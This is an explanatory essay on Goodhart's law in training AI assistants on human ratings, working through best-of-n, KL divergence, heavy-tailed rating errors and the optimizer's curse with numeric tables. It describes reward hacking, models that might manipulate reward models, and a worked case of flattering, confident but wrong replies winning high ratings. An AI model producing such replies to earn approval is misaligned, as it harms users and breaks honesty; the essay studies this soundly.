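# Why average agreement between ratings and outcomes does not predict divergence under optimization

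## Ratings, outcomes and what it means to optimize a rating

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings. People judge a response or compare two, and the developer trains the assistant to give more of the kind they rated highly. This works to the extent that the responses people rate highly also benefit them. A developer can check this by following up with people some weeks later, and may well find a strong correlation between ratings and outcomes. But that correlation describes the responses the assistant gave before training, and training changes which responses it gives.

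Suppose a woman asks an assistant what to do about a manager who keeps handing her extra work. The assistant replies warmly with a specific plan to book a meeting, describe the problem, and say that she will leave if nothing changes. She gives the answer five stars before she can see how the plan turns out. Three weeks later, she has either a lighter workload or no job.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested something close to this case in a randomised trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with health, work or relationships and a control group about hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately afterwards. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had discussed a problem reported following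 the advice, but their well-being was no higher than the hobby group's. The immediate ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not predict who would follow it.

Few trials so far have measured both ratings and outcomes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment comparing a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbot left users in a better mood after conversations, but by the end of the month it had brought no improvement in loneliness, depression or general well-being. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who sought advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, and they still describe the consequences outside the conversation as largely unexamined.

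### Rating, benefit and rating error

The rating (A) is the approval a person gives a response at the time of reading it. The benefit (B) is the good the response did the person, measured later; the word "outcome" refers to that later measurement. Rating error is the part of a rating that does not reflect benefit, so that, with both on a common scale,

A = B + error.

Benefit is harder to measure than a change in how someone feels, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the UK trial, people who followed the advice gained more in well-being than people who did not, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Some of that gain probably comes from differences between people who follow suggestions and people who don't, rather than from the advice.

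Part of the error is noise, such as the reader's mood, a misreading or a habit of rating generously. Another part comes from the response itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who rates advice on the spot is rating a forecast of the outcome, and that the advice shapes this forecast. In the paper's simulated shop, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see the specifications. If the assistant wrongly says that a set has 8K, the customer is pleased and buys it. Satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, is high, but the benefit is −1, the lowest possible score, because the purchase fails the customer's requirement. Buying nothing would have scored 0.

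Correlation measures how well ratings and benefit agree. For each response, we subtract the average rating from its rating and divide by the ratings' standard deviation (their typical spread). We do the same for its benefit, multiply the two numbers, and average the products over all responses. The result lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 only if every point in a plot of benefit against rating falls on a single rising line.

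A correlation of 0.8 is high for anything that depends on human judgement. If ratings and benefit both follow bell curves, their scatter plot is a tilted oval about three times as long as it is wide. Benefit accounts for 64% of the variance in ratings and error for the other 36%, provided the error is unrelated to benefit. When two responses are picked at random, the higher-rated one did more good about four times in five. But among responses with nearly the same rating, the standard deviation of benefit is still 60% of what it is across all responses.

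### How ratings become a training signal

Training uses far more responses than people could rate, so developers train a reward model to rate responses in their place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual method. Labellers compare pairs of responses, and a language model with an added output that gives a single number learns to predict which response they preferred. It can then score any new response.

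The rating and the reward model are both proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what the developer wants, and each can go wrong separately. The reward model may mispredict ratings. Even if it predicts them perfectly, it will reproduce any error in how the ratings represent benefit. Gao and colleagues measured only the first problem and list the second as a limitation of their work.

Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the model over many rounds to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's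 strength. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). If one response scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5.

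Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring responses over the starting model's usual ones. Raising n or lowering β increases it. The result is usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. KL divergence is the average, over the new procedure's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is now than under the starting model. It is measured in nats, and zero means that nothing has changed. Discarding the lower-scoring half of all responses and doubling the probability of the rest gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and keeping only the top 1% gives 4.6.

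Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had long treated as exact for best-of-n, is an upper bound. The bound can be very loose, since a model with only two equally likely responses can never move more than 0.69 nats, however large n is. It is close to exact when every response is improbable, as is typical of long texts. The table lists the bound alongside the chance, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, that the chosen response is among the 1% of the starting model's responses that the scores rank highest.

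| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Chance that the chosen response is from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the divergence without changing ratings or benefit. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence.

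### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation between ratings and outcomes is an average over the responses studied, which normally come from the model before it is trained on the ratings. That training changes how often the model gives each kind of response, so a kind that made up one percent of the responses in the study may become most of what people receive.

If the top-rated 1% of responses in the oval cloud helped people no more than an ordinary response, the correlation would drop only from 0.8 to 0.76. That figure would not look suspicious, and a study of 1,000 responses would include only ten from the top 1%. Yet best-of-100 sampling, using the ratings themselves as scores, would choose a response from the top 1% in 63% of cases.

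Agreement can weaken at the top even when the cloud has no bad corner. In the unaltered oval, the correlation within the top 1% is about 0.38, because the ratings there differ so little that the error is larger by comparison.

Best-of-n only selects from responses that the starting model might have given. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to give responses that the starting model would almost never produce, and a study of the starting model's responses has no data on those. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this point. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a "base policy", meaning the system before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had.

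Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the self-driving cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the vehicles behind them stood still. True reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the original correlation could not have revealed this failure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from their definition.

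A high correlation is useful evidence that ratings track benefit over the responses people see now. Light optimization mostly changes how often those responses appear, so the correlation remains informative. It becomes weaker evidence as optimization pressure increases, and we can't determine how quickly from the correlation alone.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The idea is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social indicators, arguably earlier. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, although Gao and colleagues credit the modern formulation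 to an essay Keith Hoskin published a year earlier.

Goodhart and Campbell were concerned with governments measuring people who respond to being measured. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, described a version of the problem in which nobody responds to the measure. The average NBA player is around 6′7″, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the NBA. Lewis showed that the shape of a scatter plot is enough to produce this effect. If the points form an oval, the one furthest to the right is generally not the highest, because an oval has no sharp point at its upper end. He guessed that hidden trade-offs, such as extreme height reducing agility, are also common, but he doubted that they explained every case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation as above, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds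 that how much harm optimization does depends on how common extreme errors are.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these effects into four kinds, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so the goal comes out lower than the measure indicates. In the extremal kind, selection reaches extreme values of the measure, where the measure relates to the goal differently than it does in the data. In the causal kind, someone raises the measure in a way that does not raise the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. In the adversarial kind, another party with its own aims exploits the measure.

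Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency* that the kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They warn that handling one kind does not mean handling them all, and that even a high correlation between target and goal does not make hard optimization safe.

The argument about ratings and benefit rests on the regressional and extremal kinds, because selection on the rating is enough to produce them. They correspond closely to Lewis's two explanations, the oval and the hidden trade-off. The causal kind overlaps with them in practice. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional kind in their data. They set the adversarial kind aside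 because they judged their GPT-3-generation models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. That judgement was about the models of 2022, so a developer training a much stronger one cannot rely on it.

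## Why top-rated responses fall short of their ratings

Selecting for high ratings also selects for errors that raise them. This regressional effect requires only noise in the ratings, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental Goodhart effect because every inexact measure produces it. If benefit and error both follow bell curves, a few lines of algebra give the size of the shortfall and show that benefit keeps rising with the rating.

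### How much of a high rating is benefit

Suppose people rate responses on a 100-point scale, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The error in the ratings averages zero and is unrelated to benefit, and ratings and benefit correlate at 0.8. Benefit contributes 64 of the ratings' variance of 100, and error contributes 36. So on this scale, benefit has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, and error has a standard deviation of 6.

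A response rated 80 might have a benefit of 74 and an error of +6, or a benefit of 86 and an error of −6. The two errors are equally likely, but a benefit of 74 is about forty times as common as a benefit of 86, because 86 is much further out in the tail of the bell curve. Most responses rated 80 therefore have a benefit below 80.

The general rule takes one more step. When benefit and error are both normal (bell-shaped), the average benefit at each rating lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of ratings and benefit (the average product of their deviations from their own averages) divided by the variance of the ratings. Because A = B + error and the error has no relation to B, the covariance is simply Var(B). So

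expected benefit = average benefit + (rating − average rating) × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(error)).

The fraction here is 0.64, so the expected benefit of a response rated 80 is 60 + 0.64 × 20 = 72.8. The rating is therefore 7.2 points too high on average. The benefits of individual responses rated 80 vary around 72.8 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and about one in fifteen has a benefit above 80.

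Expected benefit rises by 0.64 points for each point of rating, and 0.64 is the square of the correlation, 0.8. When ratings and benefits are measured in standard deviations, the slope of the same line is the correlation itself. For example, a response rated 80 is two standard deviations above the average rating, and its expected benefit of 72.8 is 1.6 standard deviations above the average benefit. A developer can use the first slope to estimate benefit in points and the second to estimate how far up the range of benefit a response is likely to be.

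Gao and colleagues prove this identity for a proxy that equals a gold score plus noise, assuming the gold score is normally distributed and independent of the noise. The identity is exact if the noise is also normal. If the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow band, the identity holds approximately, and more closely as the band narrows. They interpret the fraction as a split of optimization effort between the gold score and the noise, in proportion to their variances. In the example, 6.4 of every 10 points that selection adds to the rating are benefit and 3.6 are error.

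The fraction is positive whenever benefit varies at all, so expected benefit rises whenever the rating does. Gao and colleagues used this to test whether noise of this kind was the only cause. It could not have been, because the gold scores in their experiments rose and then fell.

### Choosing the best of n responses

The shortfall is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling. The chosen response's rating is the largest of n draws from a bell curve, and its expected benefit is 0.8 times that rating, with both in standard units. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that the average largest draw has no exact formula, but numerical methods give it precisely. For n = 100, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists an average distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the lowest and highest draws. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the highest draw is on average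 half that distance, or 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. For other values of n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000.

The table uses the ratings themselves as scores. The second column shows how many standard deviations the rating is above average, and the third shows the same for benefit. The last column uses the 100-point scale again.

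| n | Expected rating of the chosen response | Expected benefit | Gap | Points by which the rating overstates benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 11.7 |

Best-of-100 raises benefit by 2.01 standard deviations when ratings correlate with benefit at 0.8, compared with 2.51 if the ratings were perfect. The last column shows how much a developer would overestimate the benefit by taking the winning rating at face value. This error matters most when the developer has to decide whether more optimization is worth its cost. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-100 raises the average rating by 7.4 points, but only about 4.7 of those points are benefit.

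Even when ratings correlate with benefit at only 0.3, choosing the top-rated of 100 responses raises expected benefit by about 0.75 standard deviations, though it seldom finds the most beneficial response. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the top item on one measure will still be well above average on a correlated measure, but the chance that it is also the top item on that measure falls towards 1 in n, a random pick's chance, as the number of items, n, grows.

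Best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, so this calculation should use the correlation between ratings and benefit within a prompt. If some questions are easy to answer well, responses to them will have high ratings and high benefit. This raises the correlation across all prompts but doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

### Why correlation weakens inside a selected group

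The correlation between ratings and outcomes drops among top-rated responses, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Similarly, when a university admits only applicants with very high test scores, those scores can barely predict its students' grades, though the test may still predict grades well across all applicants.

In standard units, benefit is the sum of 0.8 times the rating and a remainder with a standard deviation of 0.6. The remainder has no relation to the rating, so selecting responses by rating leaves it as large as before. The part that the rating explains shrinks along with the spread of the ratings. Write ρ for the overall correlation and s for the standard deviation of ratings inside the selected group, as a share of their standard deviation overall. Then

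correlation inside the group = ρs / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²s²).

Among the top 1% of ratings, s is about 0.31. The explained part of benefit has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.25, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6. Benefit therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.65 within the group, and its correlation with ratings there is 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.38. The next table gives the correlation for other groups, along with their average benefit in standard deviations above the average of all responses.

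| Responses selected | Spread of ratings (s) | Correlation inside the group | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 2.69 |

As selection on the rating gets stricter, the correlation falls while the expected benefit rises. Harmless noise alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 across all responses and 0.38 among the top 1%, so a weak correlation at the top doesn't prove harm. The slope of expected benefit against rating is more informative. In this model, a one-point difference in rating goes with a 0.64-point difference in expected benefit in every group in the table, because selecting on the rating narrows the range of ratings without changing the slope. A slope that flattened towards the top would be a real warning.

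*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that with normal errors the correlation inside the top fraction goes to zero as the fraction shrinks, though extremely slowly. By the formula above, it would still be about 0.24 among the top one in a million responses. The paper counts a correlation near zero as a weak form of Goodhart's law, and elsewhere describes the weak form as the point at which further optimization is useless for the goal. The second description doesn't fit normal errors, because expected benefit keeps rising without limit even as the correlation approaches zero.

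### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Francis Galton observed the same effect in the 1880s, when he found that unusually tall parents tend to have children who are taller than average but closer to the average than the parents are. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever two measures correlate imperfectly.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes what happens when a firm estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler suggest that repeated disappointments of this kind may be one reason managers distrust the analyses behind such estimates.

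Their proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, does not assume bell curves. Applied to responses, it compares the chosen response with R, the response that truly did the most good. The chosen response has the highest rating, so its rating is at least as high as R's, while its benefit is no higher than R's. Its error, meaning its rating minus its benefit, is therefore at least as high as R's error. R is the best response by benefit, whatever its rating, so its error averages zero, and the chosen response's error must average zero or more.

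The proof shows the direction of the error but not its size. In Smith and Winkler's first example, three projects have exactly equal value, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, and with ten such projects by 1.54. They call this in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the projects apart. The overestimate shrinks as the projects differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for projects that differ, which their original simulation had made too small. When the values of three projects lie one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

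This matters for a model that gives similar answers each time. In the 100-point example, benefit had a variance of 64. If a model's responses to a prompt became more alike and that variance dropped to 16, with people's errors unchanged, the slope would fall from 0.64 to 0.31, so less than a third of each extra rating point would be benefit. Training on ratings may well reduce the variance in this way, since it makes a model produce mostly the kinds of response that people rate highly.

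Some errors do no harm because they affect every option equally. Smith and Winkler consider two projects of equal value whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the firm will then choose an overestimated project. If the errors always match, the winning estimate is too high only half the time and is correct on average. Similarly, if a rater adds ten points to every response, the same response still wins.

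### Correcting ratings by shrinkage

Because the shortfall is predictable, a developer can correct for it in advance. The correction multiplies each rating's distance from the average by the slope and adds the result to the average, so a rating of 80 becomes 72.8 and a rating of 50 becomes 53.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every rating towards the average. It is a simple case of Bayesian estimation, which here combines the rating with prior knowledge of how benefit varies across responses. Smith and Winkler recommend it as "disciplined skepticism" and show that a decision-maker who uses such estimates is not disappointed on average.

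Demski and Garrabrant therefore describe regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest Goodhart effect to beat. But they add that the Bayesian calculation is very often too hard to carry out, and that its result can be trusted only if its assumptions include something close to the truth. Ben-Haim raises the second problem by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is to estimate them from the group of responses itself, which statisticians call a hierarchical approach. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article from the following year both used this approach.

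Shrinkage gives the developer a more accurate estimate of how good the chosen response will be, but it often doesn't change which response is chosen. If the same slope applies to every response, the ratings stay in the same order and best-of-n picks the same winner.

Correcting the ratings can change which response is chosen when some ratings are more reliable than others. Suppose one person rates a response 82, and nine people rate another an average of 80. If the error is pure noise that differs from person to person, averaging nine ratings cuts its variance from 36 to 4 and raises the slope from 0.64 to 0.94. The corrected scores are 74.1 and 78.8, so the second response now ranks higher. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is always exactly 10 above or 10 below it, with even odds. The correlation between the two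 is only about 0.1, but anyone who knows how the error works can tell from the proxy's value whether it is too high or too low, and remove the error almost entirely. Choosing the best of four by the raw proxy would gain about 0.55 standard deviations of the goal, while choosing by the corrected value would gain 1.03.

The correction depends on how the variance of the ratings splits between benefit and error. The total variance is easy to observe, but the split is not. Suppose a developer estimates the error variance at 16 when it is really 36. The slope then comes out at 0.84 instead of 0.64, and the corrected forecast for best-of-100 is still 5 points too high. Such underestimates are likely, because the simplest way to measure error is to ask people to rate the same response again, and that detects only the errors that vary between ratings. If advice is persuasive but wrong, nine people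 may overrate it just as one would. Averaging their ratings then leaves the error in place, and the correction seems more precise than it is.

A developer who has measured outcomes for a sample of responses can estimate the slope directly by fitting a line to benefit against rating, without splitting the variance. Most of the sample will be ordinary responses, so the slope will mostly describe them. Using it to correct the highest ratings assumes that the relationship is still linear there. It will not be if the error depends on benefit, for example if the most harmful responses are also the most overrated. In that case no single multiplier can correct the ratings, and benefit may stop rising with them.

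## How benefit can fall as ratings rise

When benefit and error both follow bell curves, expected benefit keeps rising with the rating. Expected benefit can fall only if that model is wrong in some way. People's errors may be heavy-tailed, which makes an extreme rating more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge benefit. Or the error may depend on the kind of response, so that a rare kind earns high ratings and does harm. Either can cause tail divergence, in which benefit levels off or falls among top-rated responses while their ratings keep rising.

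### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a response's rating is 8 units above average, and that benefit and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The response might combine a benefit 4 units above average with an error of 4, or an average benefit with an error of 8. The first combination is about nine million times as likely, because under a bell curve one deviation of 8 is far rarer than two deviations of 4. Selecting for ratings of 8 therefore yields responses with high benefit as well as large error.

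Now suppose that the frequency of large errors falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/x⁴, where x is the size of the error. An error of 8 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 4, while a benefit of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than an average one. An average benefit with an error of 8 is therefore about 190 times as likely as a benefit of 4 with an error of 4, so nearly all of the rating is error.

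A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Bell curves are light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. If the density of errors falls as 1/x⁴, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. The exponential distribution is on the border, since each further unit cuts the remaining errors by the same fraction. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains the result as selection pressure going wherever it raises the rating most. If a further unit of error is only slightly rarer and a further unit of benefit is much rarer, strict selection raises error rather than benefit.

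*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calculates how different kinds of error affect the average benefit of selected responses when benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If ratings and benefit have a correlation of 0.9 and the errors are exponential and unrelated to benefit, average benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.86 as selection narrows to the top 14% of ratings. It then stays constant however strict the selection becomes. Past that point, a response can be selected only if error raises its rating, and with exponential errors, raising the threshold removes the same fraction of responses at every level of benefit.

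With power-law errors, whose frequency falls as a fixed power of their size, benefit eventually falls as ratings rise. At the same correlation, and with a power of 3.5, average benefit peaks at 0.90 in the top 10% of ratings, then falls to 0.78 in the top 1% and 0.63 in the top 0.1%, approaching the 0.5 average of unselected responses. This happens because power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to the threshold. At a power of 3.5, that amount is two thirds of the threshold. Suppose responses are selected if their rating is at least 3. A response with a benefit of 1 needs an error of at least 2, and the selected ones have an average rating of 4.3. A response with a benefit of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and the selected ones have an average rating of 5, so the worst selected responses have the highest ratings on average.

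The paper turns this into a rule of thumb for errors of this kind. A developer should not select a fraction of responses smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This minimum is about 48% when the correlation is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These thresholds are too strict even for the paper's own model. Its derivation uses a variance of 1 for benefit, but a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the correct variance, which the figures above use, benefit peaks at about the top 10% when the correlation is 0.9 and the top 3.5% when it is 0.99. A developer who stopped at 48% would get an average benefit of 0.75 instead of the available 0.90.

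The rule also assumes that benefit has a ceiling. When benefit also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, the paper's plot shows benefit starting to fall only near the top one in four million, whereas a developer following the rule would have stopped at one in 256. The rule is right that under heavy-tailed errors, even with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.99, benefit can start to fall at selection levels that developers use every day. One example is best-of-100, which usually picks something from the top few percent.

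### Selecting above a threshold

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about the average benefit of responses rated above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. Both assume that error is independent of benefit, without assuming a particular formula for either.

One theorem for heavy-tailed error requires three conditions. First, benefit must have a finite average. Second, the error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, because when the sum is huge, one of the two errors nearly always accounts for most of it. Third, benefit must have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If both tails follow power laws, the exponent for benefit must be larger than the exponent for error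 by more than one. Under these conditions, as the rating threshold rises, the average benefit of the responses above it returns to the average benefit of all responses.

The other theorem covers errors with light tails, such as bell curves, where the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t as t grows. If benefit also has no upper limit, average benefit above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, for which the ratio of those two chances stays constant. Kwa and colleagues find a similar divide between heavy and light tails in training with a KL penalty.

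*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a follow-up to the LessWrong essay, shows that when rating errors are independent of benefit, selecting on ratings is never worse on average than choosing at random, whatever the tails look like. For any fixed error, selecting on the rating means selecting responses whose benefit exceeds some level, and their average benefit can't be lower than the average for all responses. Since this is true for every value of the error, it is true overall. Heavy-tailed errors can still erase everything that selection has gained.

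### When error depends on benefit

Assuming that errors are independent of benefit is convenient but probably wrong. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that more complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge, so both benefit and error vary more for them. In other cases good work is easier to judge, as with formal proofs that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues also doubt independence because the reward models they examined seemed light-tailed, and light tails with independent errors should rule out the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and benefit are linked, although they allow that a better search might find heavy tails or that the models Gao and colleagues used had them.

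Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify the possible results by how average benefit changes as the rating threshold rises.

| Name | Average benefit above a rising threshold |
|---|---|
| Benign | Goes to its highest possible value, though the correlation inside the selected group goes to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its highest possible value |
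| Strong | Goes to its lowest possible value |

By this definition, bell-shaped benefit and error are benign, and exponential errors with a bounded benefit are weak. The meanings of these terms vary between papers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls independent power-law errors strong because higher ratings go with lower benefit inside the selected group. The table above classifies them as weak because benefit returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

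Majka and El-Mhamdi first show that the outcome stays benign if benefit and error are jointly normal (each is bell-shaped and any link between them is linear) and benefit varies more than error. In that model, the slope of expected benefit against rating is the same at every rating and has the same sign as the overall correlation. A positive correlation across all responses therefore rules out a downturn, even if worse responses tend to be more overrated. In the 100-point example of the previous section, giving error a correlation of −0.5 with benefit lowers the overall correlation between rating and benefit from 0.80 to 0.69 and average benefit in the top 1% from 2.13 standard deviations to 1.85, but benefit never turns down. Dependence between benefit and error can cause a downturn when it is uneven and concentrated among the highest-rated responses.

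Their second result is an example. Benefit averages 1 and can't be less than 0, and the error has a power-law tail whose largest values come mostly with the smallest benefits. As the threshold rises, average benefit falls to 0. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In this setting, how error and benefit are linked matters as much as how heavy the tail is.

Benefit can fall as ratings rise even if the ratings are right on average at every level of benefit. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which people rate very good and very bad responses perfectly, but their ratings of middling responses (those within one standard deviation of average benefit) have bell-shaped, light-tailed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Average benefit falls from 0.74 among the top 37% of ratings to 0.34 among the top 5%, because most of the highest ratings go to middling responses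 with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say average benefit approaches 0 as selection gets stricter, but it actually approaches 1, the top edge of the middling range. If the light-tailed errors were independent of benefit, it would grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that average benefit can even go to minus infinity when errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of benefit, if the worst responses have the heaviest-tailed errors.

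These examples are mathematical constructions, but a simulation in the same paper is closer to a real product. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The goal is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, and the measure uses the same formula but underestimates how strongly past content sways the user. Across a wide range of candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 candidates, the one that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, when the best available goal score was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and the paper doesn't present it as strong evidence, but it shows how one wrong assumption about people can produce errors that are harmless for most candidates and enormous for the ones that selection favours.

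### A rare kind of response that pleases and harms

Suppose a small share of an assistant's replies are confident, flattering and wrong. One might tell the woman with the overbearing manager that she is obviously indispensable and should threaten to quit. She would probably rate that reply higher than a careful one, though it would do her more harm.

Suppose 99.5% of responses are ordinary. Their ratings and benefits both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The other 0.5% of responses are misleading. Their ratings average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each has a benefit of −2, which is worse than about 98% of ordinary responses.

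Across all responses, the correlation between ratings and benefit is 0.75. It would be 0.80 if no responses were misleading. A developer would consider both figures good. The table shows the effect of selecting responses by rating, with the shares and averages calculated from the two bell curves.

| Responses selected | Share that are misleading | Average benefit | Average benefit with no misleading responses |
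|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | −0.01 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 5% | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 47% | 0.29 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.3% | 66% | −0.39 | 2.44 |
| Top 0.1% | 60% | −0.05 | 2.69 |
| Top 0.01% | 23% | 2.0 | 3.17 |

Nearly every misleading response has a rating above 2.4, a level that fewer than one in a hundred ordinary responses reach. In the top 10%, good ordinary responses outnumber misleading ones by about 19 to 1, so the misleading ones barely lower the average benefit. In the top 1% the two kinds are almost equal in number, and in the top 0.3% most responses are misleading, so the average response there does harm. Average benefit rises again at still higher ratings, because the ratings of misleading responses cluster closely around 3 and very few go much above 4. The few responses rated higher than that are mostly ordinary and very good.

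Best-of-n sampling with the ratings as scores gives a similar rise and fall.

| n | Chance that the chosen response is misleading | Expected benefit | Expected benefit with no misleading responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 7% | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 34% | 0.69 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 61% | −0.11 | 2.59 |

Expected benefit peaks at about 1.2 when n is near 20. Best-of-100 gives less benefit than best-of-4, and best-of-1,000 gives less than not optimizing, although the average rating of the chosen response keeps rising as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls this rise and fall in benefit the characteristic pattern of reward hacking in best-of-n sampling.

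The result depends on how common the misleading kind of response is. If it made up 0.25% of responses instead of 0.5%, average benefit would be 1.18 in the top 1% and 0.60 in the top 0.1%. Both averages are far below what the bell-curve model predicts, but still positive. A developer can't determine this share from the overall correlation, which would be about 0.77 in this case.

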